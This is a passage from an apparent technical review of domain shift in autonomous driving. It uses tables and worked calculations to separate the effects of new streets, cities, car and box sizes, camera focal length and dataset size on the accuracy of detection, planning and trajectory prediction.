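| Test locations | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
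| New streets, same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| New cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, new streets account for 46.5 of the 51.3 points lost, or 91%. On Argoverse 2, they account for 10.1 of 19.8, or 51%. One likely reason is that nuScenes covers about 5 km² and Argoverse 2 about 17 km², so a model trained on nuScenes has fewer streets from which to learn what roads generally look like.

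In nuScenes, Lilja and colleagues always kept Boston and at least one Singapore district in training. The last row therefore tests other parts of Singapore, and the 91% doesn't show that a new country hardly matters. The test scenes also differ from row to row, and some may be harder. Within Argoverse 2, the score for new cities ranges from 40.5 to 48.8 depending on which cities the model has not seen. That range is almost as large as the difference between the scores for new streets and new cities.

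The same distinction applies to planning. Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive on a version of Lilja and colleagues' nuScenes split, which keeps training and test streets separate. Its path error was 0.76 m, up from 0.61 m on the standard split. The error of the Boston-trained SparseDrive described earlier rose by between 0.45 and 0.71 m in Singapore. If new streets also added 0.15 m to this model's error, they would explain about a fifth to a third of the increase, and the change of country would explain the rest. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different training data.

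Conditions also vary within Singapore. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, the path error is 0.26 m higher in Holland Village than in One-North. Traffic keeps left in both districts, so driving side can't explain the difference.

### Planners in a city they have not seen

NAVSIM takes its scenes from nuPlan, a dataset recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Removing one city from the training data also makes the training set smaller, but the drop in score in the remaining cities shows how much the smaller set affects performance. In Poh and colleagues' Pittsburgh test, described earlier, subtracting the drop in the other cities from the drop in Pittsburgh leaves 10.3 points for DiffusionDrive and 2.9 for the baseline without cameras or lidar. The difference of 7.4 points estimates how much the missing city affects the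 model's use of its sensors. The same calculation gives 7.1 points for Latent TransFuser (LTF), a planner that uses only cameras.

The contrary result of Löwens and colleagues came from another camera-based planner, DrivoR, whose score in Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when they removed the city from its training data. On the same benchmark, NAVSIMv2, but without its rendered scenes, Poh and colleagues measured losses of 19.4 points for DiffusionDrive and 15.9 for LTF. DrivoR also does worse on unfamiliar streets, losing 3.4 points in their test with separate streets. The rendered scenes are therefore the more likely explanation for the disagreement. Testing DrivoR on recorded Pittsburgh scenes, with and without Pittsburgh in its training data, would help check this.

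In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) kept the planner fixed and varied only how its image network was first trained. Networks trained to classify labelled photographs lost much more performance in new cities than networks trained on unlabelled images, particularly where driving conventions changed. The effect of a new city therefore depends partly on the model. Singapore is the only city in either dataset where traffic drives on the left, and its road markings, buildings and vegetation also differ, so the extra loss there cannot be attributed specifically to driving on the left.

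The score can also mislead when a planner moves to a new city. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuned a planner on three nuPlan cities and tested it in a city left out of the fine-tuning. Its planned paths strayed less to the side, but it drove worse in closed loop.

They also tested a planner trained at four sites at three new ones in Japan. Its average sideways offset was 4.5 m on a research campus, 4.8 m in a suburb and 31.9 m in an open park. They measured this offset from the direction of the starting lane, so a bend in the route increases it even when the car drives perfectly. Part of the difference between sites may therefore come from the shape of the routes.

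Some scores can't be used to calculate an inference gap. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that its measure of realistic driving depends on the city, so values from two cities aren't comparable. The measure can still be used to compare two models in the same city. In Boston and Pittsburgh, planners trained in Singapore and then adapted without local human driving data clearly outperformed those that were not adapted.

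### Matching what else differs

A tester can remove some of the remaining differences before attributing a loss to the city or the weather:

1. List what else changes between the two sets of recordings, such as season, road type, traffic and number of drives.
2. Keep all test streets out of the training data for both domains.
3. Select test scenes so that both sets have the same mix of roads and traffic, or weight the scenes to give that mix.
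4. Reduce the larger training set to the size of the smaller one.
5. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole drives.

Road type matters because a fleet may record a city centre in one place and suburbs in another. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) finds that the nuPlan recordings from Boston cover a more urban area than those from Singapore. The most complex type of scene appears 2,544 times in Boston and 1,518 times in Singapore. Suppose a planner scores 90 in simple scenes and 60 in complex ones, whatever the city. If 40% of the scenes are complex in one city and 20% in another, its averages are 78 and 84. The six-point difference disappears once both test sets contain the same share of complex scenes. *RoCA* (2025) uses a simple form of this matching in a separate comparison of Boston and Singapore, limited to scenes where the car has to turn.

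The number of pedestrians in a dataset can change a detector's score even if the detector works equally well. Kirkland's training data has about 1.3 labelled pedestrians per frame, against about 14 in Waymo's main dataset. Suppose a detector correctly finds 80 pedestrians in a set of frames and raises 20 false alarms, giving a precision of 80%. With a tenth as many pedestrians, it would find 8 and still raise 20 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 29%. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PV-RCNN's AP for pedestrians falls from 65.3 on the main dataset to 24.5 on Kirkland, and some of that loss may reflect how rare pedestrians are in Kirkland. Testing the detector on frames from the main dataset with equally few pedestrians would show how much.

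Season is harder to match. If a fleet recorded its rainy drives in autumn and its dry ones in summer, the rainy drives will also have more bare trees and shorter days. Comparing wet and dry drives on the same roads in the same month would remove most of this difference, but few public datasets have enough such drives.

Equal subsampling controls for the amount of training data. In Qian and colleagues' test, the Singapore-only detector had less than half as much training data as the detector it was compared with. Training a third version on an equally small sample drawn from both cities would separate the effect of the missing city from the effect of having less data. The same method would make the rain comparison fairer. Kirkland's training set has 80 drive segments, so the tester could draw 80 from Waymo's dry recordings.

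However, the number of frames is a poor measure of a training set's size. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the standard split but by no more than 0.7 on new streets. Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes but covers only 1.7 times as many 60 m squares. Two training sets are therefore comparable only if they contain similar numbers of both places and frames.

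Poh and colleagues show how much matching the test scenes can change a result. They compared LTF trained on the standard NAVSIM split with LTF trained on separate streets. The scores differed by 0.3 points when each version had its own test set, but by 3.8 points on identical scenes. The baseline without sensors lost 1.5 points with the new split on identical scenes, although it had seemed to gain 2.3 when each version had its own test set. The two test sets had different mixes of cities, with Las Vegas making up 33.5% of one and 55.6% of the other.

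When the scenes can't be identical, weighting the results by city helps. In another set of scenes, the baseline without sensors appeared to benefit from familiar streets, although it can't recognise them. Almost all the scenes from Las Vegas and Pittsburgh were on familiar streets, and the baseline's scores under the two splits differed most in those cities. After Poh and colleagues weighted the results by city, the baseline's apparent benefit fell to 0.6 points, within the margin of error. DiffusionDrive still gained 5.9 points from familiar streets, and LTF gained 10.5.

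Frames from one drive resemble one another, so a test set of thousands of scenes may contain only a few dozen independent cases. The Pittsburgh results come from 22 drives. In one comparison, LTF seemed to do 2.8 points better on unfamiliar streets when trained on the new split, and the margin of error excluded zero. Almost all of this advantage came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Without those drives, it was 0.2 points.

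## Correcting one difference at a time: the dispute over car size

A tester with two mismatched datasets can correct one difference between them and measure how much of the lost score returns. Everything else stays as it is in the target domain, so a perfect correction would recover the factor's last-change effect. In practice, most corrections fix only part of the difference or also fix unrelated errors.

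The most influential finding of this kind came from Wang and colleagues, whose 2020 tests produced the 60.6-point drop from KITTI to nuScenes. They concluded that differences in car size were the main obstacle. Germany's best-selling car was then a compact about 4 m long, while America's best-selling vehicle was a 5 m pickup truck. The average labelled car is 3.89 m long in KITTI and between 4.51 and 4.80 m in the other four datasets they used (Waymo, nuScenes, Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, and Lyft from Palo Alto). Later tests found that car size had a very large effect for some pairs of datasets and a small one for others.

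### Cars found but badly boxed

A detector can fail on a car by missing it or by drawing a box that overlaps too little with the true one. To find out which was happening, Wang and colleagues tested all five of their PointRCNN detectors on KITTI and gradually lowered the required overlap (IoU) from its usual 0.7. The scores of the detectors trained on other datasets rose immediately and levelled off below 0.4, close to the KITTI-trained detector's score, so these detectors had been finding the cars but drawing inaccurate boxes.

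Wrong sizes alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a detector centres a box of Waymo's average car size exactly on an average KITTI car. The predicted box has a volume of 18.1 m³ and the true one 9.6 m³, so the IoU is 0.53. The detection fails at a threshold of 0.7 but passes at 0.4. Under the nuScenes rule, the same error would not be penalised.

A lower threshold also helped Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger's ZOD-trained detectors far more on the Rooftop data than on ZOD itself. But the threshold test shows only that the boxes are wrong, not whether the error is in their size, position or direction.

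### Three repairs of one factor

Wang and colleagues then repaired the sizes in three ways. These are the steps for a PointRCNN trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo:

- To substitute true sizes, they took every predicted box that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2 and gave it that car's true length, width and height. The centre of its base and its direction stayed the same. This is an oracle correction, since it uses the test labels.
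- To resize the training cars, they enlarged every labelled KITTI car by the difference between the two datasets' averages (0.91 m in length, 0.49 m in width and 0.26 m in height). They stretched the lidar points inside each box to fit and trained the detector further on the altered scans.
- To shift the predictions, they left the detector alone and added the same three differences to every box it produced.

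The table shows AP for cars at moderate difficulty, in 3D and in bird's-eye view, which ignores height. The shares were calculated for this report by dividing the AP points each repair recovered by the training gap.

| Repair | 3D AP | Share of gap | Bird's-eye AP | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | | 43.9 | |
| Shifted predictions | 13.1 | 1% | 69.1 | 60% |
| Resized training cars | 49.4 | 67% | 74.9 | 74% |
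| True sizes | 63.0 | 91% | 79.4 | 85% |
| Trained on Waymo instead | 67.9 | 100% | 85.9 | 100% |

In 3D, the share of the loss attributed to car size is 1%, 67% or 91%, depending on which of three repairs is used. Shifting the predictions did especially badly, and Wang and colleagues suspect overcorrection. The KITTI-trained detector already draws somewhat larger boxes for larger cars, so adding the full size difference makes them too big. Since the same repair works well in bird's-eye view, most of the error must be vertical. If the detector already had the height right, an extra 0.26 m would reduce the overlap in height to 87%, and the box's footprint would need an IoU of 0.80 instead of 0.70 to pass.

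When a model trained on KITTI was tested on Argoverse, shifting its predictions lowered the 3D score from 22.3 to 7.9 but raised the bird's-eye score from 44.9 to 59.9. A tester who tried only this correction and checked only the 3D score would have concluded that car size was harmless.

Resizing is imperfect because a stretched car keeps its original number of lidar points. The back of an average Waymo car is about 50% larger than that of a KITTI car, so it would reflect more beams. Resizing is also not always the better of the two practical repairs. From Lyft to Waymo, where the average sizes differ much less, resizing lowered the 3D score from 53.2 to 51.3, while shifting the predictions raised the score to 60.8.

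Wang and colleagues also trained the KITTI detector further on just ten labelled Waymo scenes, which raised its score to 55.3, higher than resizing did. This result is useful to an operator but is weak evidence about car size, because training on those scenes also adapts the detector to Waymo's lidar, streets and labelling rules.

### The same oracle for the local detector

A detector trained on KITTI scores 22.3 on Argoverse, and 50.9 when given the true car sizes. A detector trained on Argoverse scores only 44.2, so the oracle appears to recover 131% of the gap. Differences in car size cannot account for more than 100% of it. The figure is higher because even detectors trained on Argoverse get some sizes wrong, and the true sizes correct these ordinary errors as well as those caused by the change of domain.

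The remedy is to give the local detector the true car sizes too. Any remaining gap between the detectors must then have other causes, and the reduction in the gap is the part attributable to size. Wang and colleagues published the scores for this comparison in their supplement but did not use them in their main argument. The last two columns are calculated here from the 3D scores.

| Test on | KITTI detector, plain / true sizes | Local detector, plain / true sizes | Share without control | Share with control |
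|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 22.3 / 50.9 | 44.2 / 60.1 | 131% | 58% |
| nuScenes | 8.3 / 18.2 | 21.2 / 25.4 | 77% | 44% |
| Lyft | 33.7 / 54.3 | 65.5 / 66.9 | 65% | 60% |
| Waymo | 12.3 / 63.0 | 67.9 / 74.4 | 91% | 79% |

In three of the four moves, box size still accounts for more of the gap than all other factors combined. The control matters most for Argoverse, where the local detector gains 15.9 points when given the true sizes, and least for Lyft, where it gains 1.4.

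Even the controlled share could be too low, because a wrong size can also put the box in the wrong place. A lidar usually sees only the near side of a car. Suppose a KITTI-trained detector places the rear of a 4.80 m car correctly but assumes a length of 3.89 m. The centre of its box is then 0.46 m too close to the lidar. Correcting the length without moving the centre gives an IoU of 0.83. If the detector also fits one side of the car and underestimates the width, correcting both dimensions gives an IoU of only 0.67, and the box still fails. The oracle would count that failure as a position error, although the wrong size caused it.

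### Tuning the default box

Many detectors start from an anchor, a default box of fixed size, and predict corrections to it. Changing the anchor after training therefore rescales all the predicted boxes without any retraining. In 2024, Eskandar and colleagues tested seven detectors this way, choosing for each the anchor that scored highest on labelled target data. They present this tuning as a diagnosis, not as a method for unlabelled domains. The table gives 3D AP for cars before and after tuning for four of the detectors.

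| Detector | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes | nuScenes to KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 5.4 → 35.6 | 1.3 → 14.3 | 15.0 → 27.1 |
| PointPillars | 10.5 → 65.1 | 21.0 → 23.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| SECOND | 16.4 → 66.8 | 18.7 → 21.3 | 5.0 → 41.6 |
| PV-RCNN | 9.7 → 40.9 | 20.1 → 22.3 | 14.8 → 26.7 |

A new default box quadruples the score of SECOND, a voxel-based detector, on KITTI, but the same change adds only 2.6 points on nuScenes. Average car sizes explain the contrast well. An average nuScenes car and an average Waymo car, placed on the same centre, have an IoU of 0.87, so a detector could confuse the two sizes and still pass the 0.7 threshold. SECOND trained on nuScenes scores about 30, so most of the gap there remains after tuning. Eskandar and colleagues attribute this to the lidar, though thinning the training scans gave SECOND a similarly modest gain of 3.1 points. PointRCNN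 is the exception on nuScenes, gaining 13 points from an extremely low start.

The best anchors are harder to interpret as measurements of car size. For Waymo to KITTI, the search ended at 3.6 × 1.3 × 1.5 m, although the average KITTI car is 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 m. The detector was trained on Waymo, where cars average 2.1 m wide, with an anchor 1.6 m wide, so it must have learned to widen the anchor by a factor of about 1.3. If it does the same on KITTI, an anchor about 1.2 m wide gives the right width, which explains the narrow search result.

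This explanation fails for the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo. Waymo's cars are on average 15 cm wider, 16 cm longer and 6 cm taller, so the best anchors should be larger than the training anchors. Eskandar and colleagues tried three training anchors, and each time the best test anchor had a smaller volume and height. The gains were small, between 0.8 and 4.0 points, but they can't come from matching taller cars. An anchor size tuned on target labels can offset other errors, including errors in position. It also has an advantage because it is chosen and scored on the same data. That advantage hardly matters for a gain of 50 points but could account for some of a gain of two or three.

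Correcting for car size during training gives similarly mixed results. Random object scaling resizes each training car by a random factor, so the detector trains on many sizes without using car sizes from the target domain.

| Detector trained on Waymo | Waymo | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 57.4 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| SECOND, random scaling | 49.0 | 41.9 | 14.1 |
| CenterPoint | 58.5 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
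| CenterPoint, random scaling | 53.3 | 34.5 | 16.6 |

Scaling raises SECOND's score by 25.5 points on KITTI but lowers it by 4.6 on nuScenes and 8.4 on Waymo. A detector trained on cars of every size presumably has less basis for estimating a car's size when only a few lidar points show where the car ends. Both kinds of detector fail on KITTI because they have learned the sizes of Waymo's cars, not because of anchors, since CenterPoint has no anchors and also fails there without scaling.

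Repairs can also vary from one run to the next. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, tested a Waymo-trained PV-RCNN on KITTI, where it scored 18.9, against 70.5 for a KITTI-trained version. Random scaling raised the score to 35.6. They then added self-training, in which the detector labels unlabelled KITTI scans and learns from those labels. Scores ranged from 28.3 to 68.2, closing between 18% and 96% of the original gap, depending on which scans they used and when they stopped training. Self-training is also a poor tool for attribution because it adapts the detector to the new lidar and streets as well as the new cars.

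One way to check a correction for car size is to apply it between domains where car sizes don't differ. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023) simulates several lidars whose scans contain objects with the same size statistics. For transfer from 64 beams to 32 and 16, it compares resizing objects to the target's average size, self-training with random scaling, and dropping scan lines to match the target lidar. Any gain from resizing in such a test must come from something other than a difference in car size.

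### Wider cars or wider boxes

In all these tests, "car size" means the size of the labelled box, which depends on both the cars and the people who drew the boxes. The widths give reason to suspect that differences in labelling play a part.

Zhang and colleagues scored each dimension separately, counting a length, width or height as correct if the IoU between the predicted and true intervals was above 0.85. These are the results for PV-RCNN at moderate difficulty.

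| Trained on → tested on | Length | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → KITTI | 77.6 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 54.2 | 13.3 | 73.2 |
| nuScenes → nuScenes | 46.9 | 47.4 | 40.9 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 23.9 | 28.9 | 24.2 |

On KITTI, the Waymo-trained detector gets the height right nearly as often as one trained on KITTI, but it almost never gets the width right. The threshold exaggerates this contrast. If the detector predicted Waymo's average car everywhere, an average KITTI car would give an IoU of 0.77 in width, which fails, and just over 0.85 in height, which passes. Length would also fail, at 0.81, so its length score of 54.2 shows that the detector does shorten its boxes for shorter cars. On nuScenes, the loss is spread over all three dimensions, which fits a sparser lidar better than a difference in car size.

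In the anchor search for SECOND, width also produced the largest gain. Using the best length raised AP from 11.1 to 24.6, then adding the best width raised it to 65.0 and the best height to 68.2. Eskandar and colleagues changed the dimensions only in this order, so part of the 40-point gain from width may have depended on correcting the length first.

Wang and colleagues averaged the sizes of cars sold in Germany and the United States over the previous four years, which allows a comparison between labelled boxes and real cars.

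| Average size (m) | Length | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI boxes | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Cars sold in Germany | 4.40 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| Waymo boxes | 4.80 | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| Cars sold in the US | 5.15 | 1.93 | 1.75 |
| Difference between boxes | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Difference between sales | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The sales figures account for all of the difference in height, most of the difference in length, and less than a third of the difference in width, the dimension on which the detectors fail most. When Wang and colleagues resized the KITTI cars by the sales difference instead of the box difference, the detector's score on Waymo fell from 49.4 to 22.9, and the share of the gap closed fell from 67% to 19%.

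Some of the mismatch comes from which cars were on the road. KITTI dates from 2011, when German cars may have been smaller than those sold later, and no street has the same mix of cars as a sales table. But Waymo's boxes are shorter than the average car sold in America and 18 cm wider, which neither an older fleet nor fewer pickup trucks would explain. One dataset might include door mirrors in its boxes and the other leave them out. Wang and colleagues found that most boxes fit tightly around the lidar points, which is evidence against loose margins but doesn't show whether the boxes include mirrors. Boxing a few hundred cars from both datasets under one rule would show how much of the 0.49 m is a real difference in car size. This matters because a car whose detector follows a different labelling rule may drive just as safely, but one whose detector underestimates a pickup truck's length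 by a metre may not.

Datasets also differ in which vehicles they class as cars. Argoverse labels the Ford F-Series as a car, while nuScenes labels some of these pickups as trucks. Waymo has a single vehicle class, so a detector trained on it reports trucks and buses as cars, which KITTI-style tests count as false alarms. Correcting box sizes can't remove these errors, so they remain in the part of the gap that size does not explain.

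The other rival explanation is a difference in lidar point density. According to Soum-Fontez and colleagues, the average car contains 530 lidar points in Waymo and 108 in nuScenes. PointRCNN, the detector behind the original car-size result, resamples every scan to a fixed number of points before processing it, which removes part of that difference. Wang and colleagues tried the same resampling with PIXOR, which doesn't normally use it. When PIXOR was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, resampling raised its bird's-eye score from 10.0 to 23.8, so point density had caused some of the loss. When it was trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, however, resampling lowered the score from 23.4 to 14.8.

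Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell which dataset a car came from. It was almost perfect when given the lidar points, and less accurate when given only the box dimensions, which mainly set KITTI apart from the rest. They still consider size the main cause of failure, and the two findings are compatible because a difference that is easy to detect doesn't necessarily do much harm.

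The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. Differences in labelled box size are the largest single cause of loss under a strict IoU score when detectors move between KITTI and most of the American datasets. They are a minor cause between Waymo and nuScenes, and even for KITTI nobody has separated the effect of actual car size from the effect of labelling rules.

### Camera corrections in every order

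Papers that propose several corrections often present them in a cumulative ablation, a table that adds the corrections one at a time. Each gain in such a table may depend on which corrections came before, but most publications report only one order. *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports all eight combinations of three corrections for camera-based detectors, so the dependence on order can be calculated.

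They start from how large an object looks to a forward-facing camera:

size in pixels = f × S / (x − t)

Here f is the focal length in pixels, S is the object's real size, x is the distance from the dataset's origin to the object, and t is how far forward of that origin the camera sits. The focal length is about 2,070 pixels in Waymo and 1,260 in nuScenes, so a detector moved between them would misjudge distances for the same reason as one moved to a camera with a wider field of view.

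The first correction resizes all images to Waymo's focal length. The second enlarges or shrinks the patch of image that the detector examines, to allow for the camera's forward position. The third aligns the origins of the datasets' coordinate systems. The table shows the average scores of DETR3D, trained on Waymo, on five other datasets, using a form of mAP that tolerates errors in distance.

| Other corrections | Original focal lengths | Matched focal lengths |
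|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 16.3 |
| Camera position | 1.0 | 16.8 |
| Origin | 1.7 | 26.4 |
| Camera position and origin | 0.7 | 26.0 |

The other two corrections bring no improvement unless the focal lengths match. Aligning the origins adds 10.1 points once they do, but someone who tried that correction first would have seen no gain and dropped it.

In their main results, Zheng and colleagues correct the focal length first, then the origin and camera position together. That order attributes 60% of the 24.2-point improvement to the focal length and 40% to the other two. Correcting the focal length last attributes 105% to it. The Shapley values are 20.0 points for focal length, 4.7 for the origin and −0.5 for camera position. The value for camera position is too small to interpret without repeated training runs.

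The corrections also help local detectors, so they need the same control as true box sizes. Detectors trained on each of the five datasets average 34.4 without corrections and 40.8 with all three. When both sides are corrected, the gap between these detectors and the Waymo-trained detector shrinks from 32.6 points to 14.8, or by 55%. Comparing the corrected Waymo-trained detector with uncorrected local detectors would give 74%.

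Two further tests suggest that focal length matters. Zheng and colleagues digitally zoomed Waymo's own test images, which changes only the focal length and image detail. Reducing the focal length from 2,070 to 1,780 lowered the score from 57.7 to 12.5. They also compared KITTI with KITTI-360, a later dataset from the same city, which largely rules out differences in car size and surroundings as the explanation. A detector trained on KITTI-360 scored 3.2 on KITTI with the original images and 34.6 with matched focal lengths, more than a detector trained on KITTI itself. Bader and colleagues found the same sensitivity to focal length in simulated rigs.

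In the opposite direction, training on KITTI and testing on KITTI-360, matching the focal lengths raised the score only from 1.1 to 6.1, while a detector trained on KITTI-360 reached 34.7. KITTI's small training set is a likely reason, since it has 3,712 images and KITTI-360 has about 49,000. Correcting one difference may not raise the score if another problem is also keeping it low.

Part of the loss comes from where each dataset places its coordinate origin. In nuScenes, Lyft, KITTI and KITTI-360, the origin is at the lidar, roughly 1.7 to 1.8 m above the road, while in Waymo it is on the ground. This difference is a convention in the data files, and the loss it causes would not occur if an operator moved a detector between cars that share a convention. But simply moving every origin to the ground brought no significant improvement. Zheng and colleagues got their gain from aligning the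 origins by searching for the height and forward position that gave the best score on each dataset. Like a tuned anchor, a tuned origin may compensate for errors elsewhere.

The choice of score can also hide a successful camera correction, as it did with the shifted lidar boxes. For BEVDet trained on Waymo, correcting for focal length raised the average 3D score on the other datasets from 0.1 to only 3.6. When Zheng and colleagues ignored height in scoring, the corrected detector reached 13.9, because it now placed cars at the right distance but still too low.

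### Edited images

Resizing an image corrects for a difference in focal length but can't show what a camera in another position would have recorded. Embacher and colleagues use neural rendering to convert whole datasets to another camera position. A generative image model could also make a dry street wet, replace the buildings or swap compact cars for pickup trucks. The tester would then run the detector on the original and edited images and count the difference in results as the effect of the changed factor.

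The difficulty is making sure that nothing else changes. An editor that adds rain may also darken the sky or remove a distant pedestrian whose label stays in the file. Swapping a car for a longer one changes the correct bounding box and hides more of the street behind the car. As with re-rendered views, the tester can measure the editor's errors by having it reproduce the scene unchanged. People who don't know which images are edited can check that every labelled object is still in the same place and at the expected size.

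The most direct check for weather is to film the same street dry and wet, edit rain into the dry footage, and compare the detector's results on the real and edited rain. If its score drops 6 points on real rain and 15 on edited rain, the edit has added something that real rain does not. Equal drops would not prove the edit correct, since different errors can lower the score by the same amount, so the tester should also compare which objects the detector misses in each set.

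## Separating causes in trajectory prediction

A trajectory predictor turns past tracks, and usually a map, into several possible future paths, each with a probability. It gets no camera images or lidar scans, so the candidate causes of its performance drops in a new domain differ from those in perception. They include road layout, speeds and driving habits, the mix of road users, noise in the tracks, the map format, the length of the history and how far ahead the model predicts.

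Most scores are distances in metres between a predicted path and the real one, so lower is better and a loss in performance is a rise in error. Average displacement error (ADE) averages this distance over all forecast steps, and final displacement error (FDE) measures it only at the last step. The prefix "min" means only the closest of the model's K paths counts, usually K = 6. Brier-minFDE adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to that closest path. If that path ends 1 m from the car's true final position and had a probability of 0.4, minFDE is 1 and brier-minFDE is 1.36, however far off the other five paths are.

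### Putting the datasets on equal terms

The table shows how three public datasets differ and gives the common settings used in *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) and in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024).

| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | nuScenes | Feng and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
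|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 2 s | 5 s |
| Forecast tested | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s | 6 s | 4.1 s |
| Spacing of map points | 0.2–2 m | about 0.5 m | about 1 m | 0.5 m | as published |

The prediction horizon can affect error more than the dataset does. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) reports that the top-ranked path of QCNet, a 2023 predictor, ends 4.31 m from the true position after six seconds on Argoverse 2, but 2.30 m from it after 4.1 seconds on slightly different test scenes. This 2.01 m difference is larger than QCNet's training gap between Argoverse 2 and Waymo in either direction (1.19 m and 1.91 m). Comparing more datasets tends to shorten the horizon they share. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) compares 24 datasets at only three seconds.

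The procedure is:

1. Convert the datasets to the same sampling rate, coordinates and map elements, and drop anything that only one of them contains.
2. Use the same history and horizon, and select the road users to forecast by one rule.
3. Check how much these changes alter the home score and the difficulty of the task.
4. Train on equal numbers of samples from each dataset and test every version on every dataset, which gives both the inference gap and the training gap.
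5. Change one input at a time, for example by adding noise to the cleaner tracks or removing detail from the map.

Yao's thesis shows why step 3 is needed. Waymo lacks some lane boundaries and junction labels, so Yao removed them from Argoverse 2 as well, which barely changed QCNet's score. But extending Waymo's history from 1.1 to 5 seconds made the harmonised task easier than the original. Waymo's publishers had favoured road users that soon turn or change speed. When prediction starts later, part of that manoeuvre is already in the history, and the remaining motion is closer to a straight line at constant speed.

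### What remains after harmonising

Feng and colleagues trained three models on vehicle tracks from each dataset. One of them, MTR, had a brier-minFDE on Waymo of 7.38 when trained on nuScenes and 2.13 when trained on Waymo. In *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison under the UniTraj protocol and got 10.43 and 2.28. The gap is clearly real, but it was about three metres larger in the second study, even though the model and datasets were the same.

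The training sets also differ in size, from 32,000 tracks in nuScenes to 1.8 million in Waymo. Feng and colleagues therefore retrained AutoBot, the smallest of their models, on 30,000 samples from each set. The table gives AutoBot's training gaps in brier-minFDE, calculated here from the paper's scores.

| Trained on → tested on | All data | Equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 4.42 | 3.66 |
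| nuScenes → Argoverse 2 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Argoverse 2 → Waymo | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| Argoverse 2 → nuScenes | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Waymo → Argoverse 2 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 0.37 | 1.04 |

Lack of data explains only a small part of the drop in performance from nuScenes to Waymo. From Waymo to nuScenes, Waymo's size had hidden most of the effect of the mismatch between the datasets. Feng and colleagues credit Waymo's better transfer to its variety, since it has about twice the share of turns and fewer tracks that a simple extrapolation predicts well. Their explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to separate the effect of variety from that of Waymo's other distinguishing features, such as cleaner tracks.

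A common format doesn't remove the gap either. *Beyond Features* (2025) compares Argoverse 2 with a mostly German dataset that has the same structure, and each model still does best on the dataset it was trained on. The German data includes rural roads and speeds up to 150 km/h, and its maps also differ.

To rule out differences between publishers, Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan.

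| Trained in | Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The Singapore-trained model has the worst average, which the paper attributes to left-hand traffic. But the Boston-trained model has a larger training gap in Pittsburgh (1.7) than in Singapore (1.3), even though traffic keeps right in both Boston and Pittsburgh. Driving side therefore can't be the only important difference.

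### Harder data or a worse match?

Yao tested transfer between Argoverse 2 and Waymo in both directions. The models were QCNet, Forecast-MAE and two small models, EP-F and EP-Q, which represent tracks and lanes as smooth curves. The table shows gaps in the average error of each model's top-ranked path, in metres, calculated from results in the thesis.

| Model | Argoverse 2 → Waymo: inference gap | Training gap | Waymo → Argoverse 2: inference gap | Training gap |
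|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| EP-F | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| EP-Q | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Yao compares inference gaps and is surprised that most models lose more when they move from the larger Waymo dataset to the smaller Argoverse 2. For EP-Q, the gap is 0.64 m when moving to Argoverse 2 and −0.02 m when moving to Waymo. Its training gaps are almost equal, so most of this difference arises because Argoverse 2 is harder, even for models trained on it. QCNet's training gaps are still unequal, perhaps partly because memory limits forced Yao to give its Waymo version fewer road users and map elements. Training gaps also differ slightly because the Argoverse models trained on a six-second horizon and the Waymo models on 4.1 seconds.

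Yao suggests three explanations for the asymmetry: noisier tracks in Argoverse 2, the easier harmonised task in Waymo, and model settings tuned for Argoverse 2. None has been tested separately. The noise is small but could affect predictions. A smooth curve fitted to five seconds of a vehicle's track misses the recorded positions by an average of 5.1 cm along the direction of travel in Argoverse 2 and 2.2 cm in Waymo. If a model estimated speed from two points 0.1 seconds apart, a 5 cm position error could produce a speed error of 0.5 m/s, which would put the predicted position off by about 2 m after 4.1 seconds. Models use longer histories, so the real effect should be smaller. Adding noise to Waymo's tracks to match Argoverse 2 would measure this effect.

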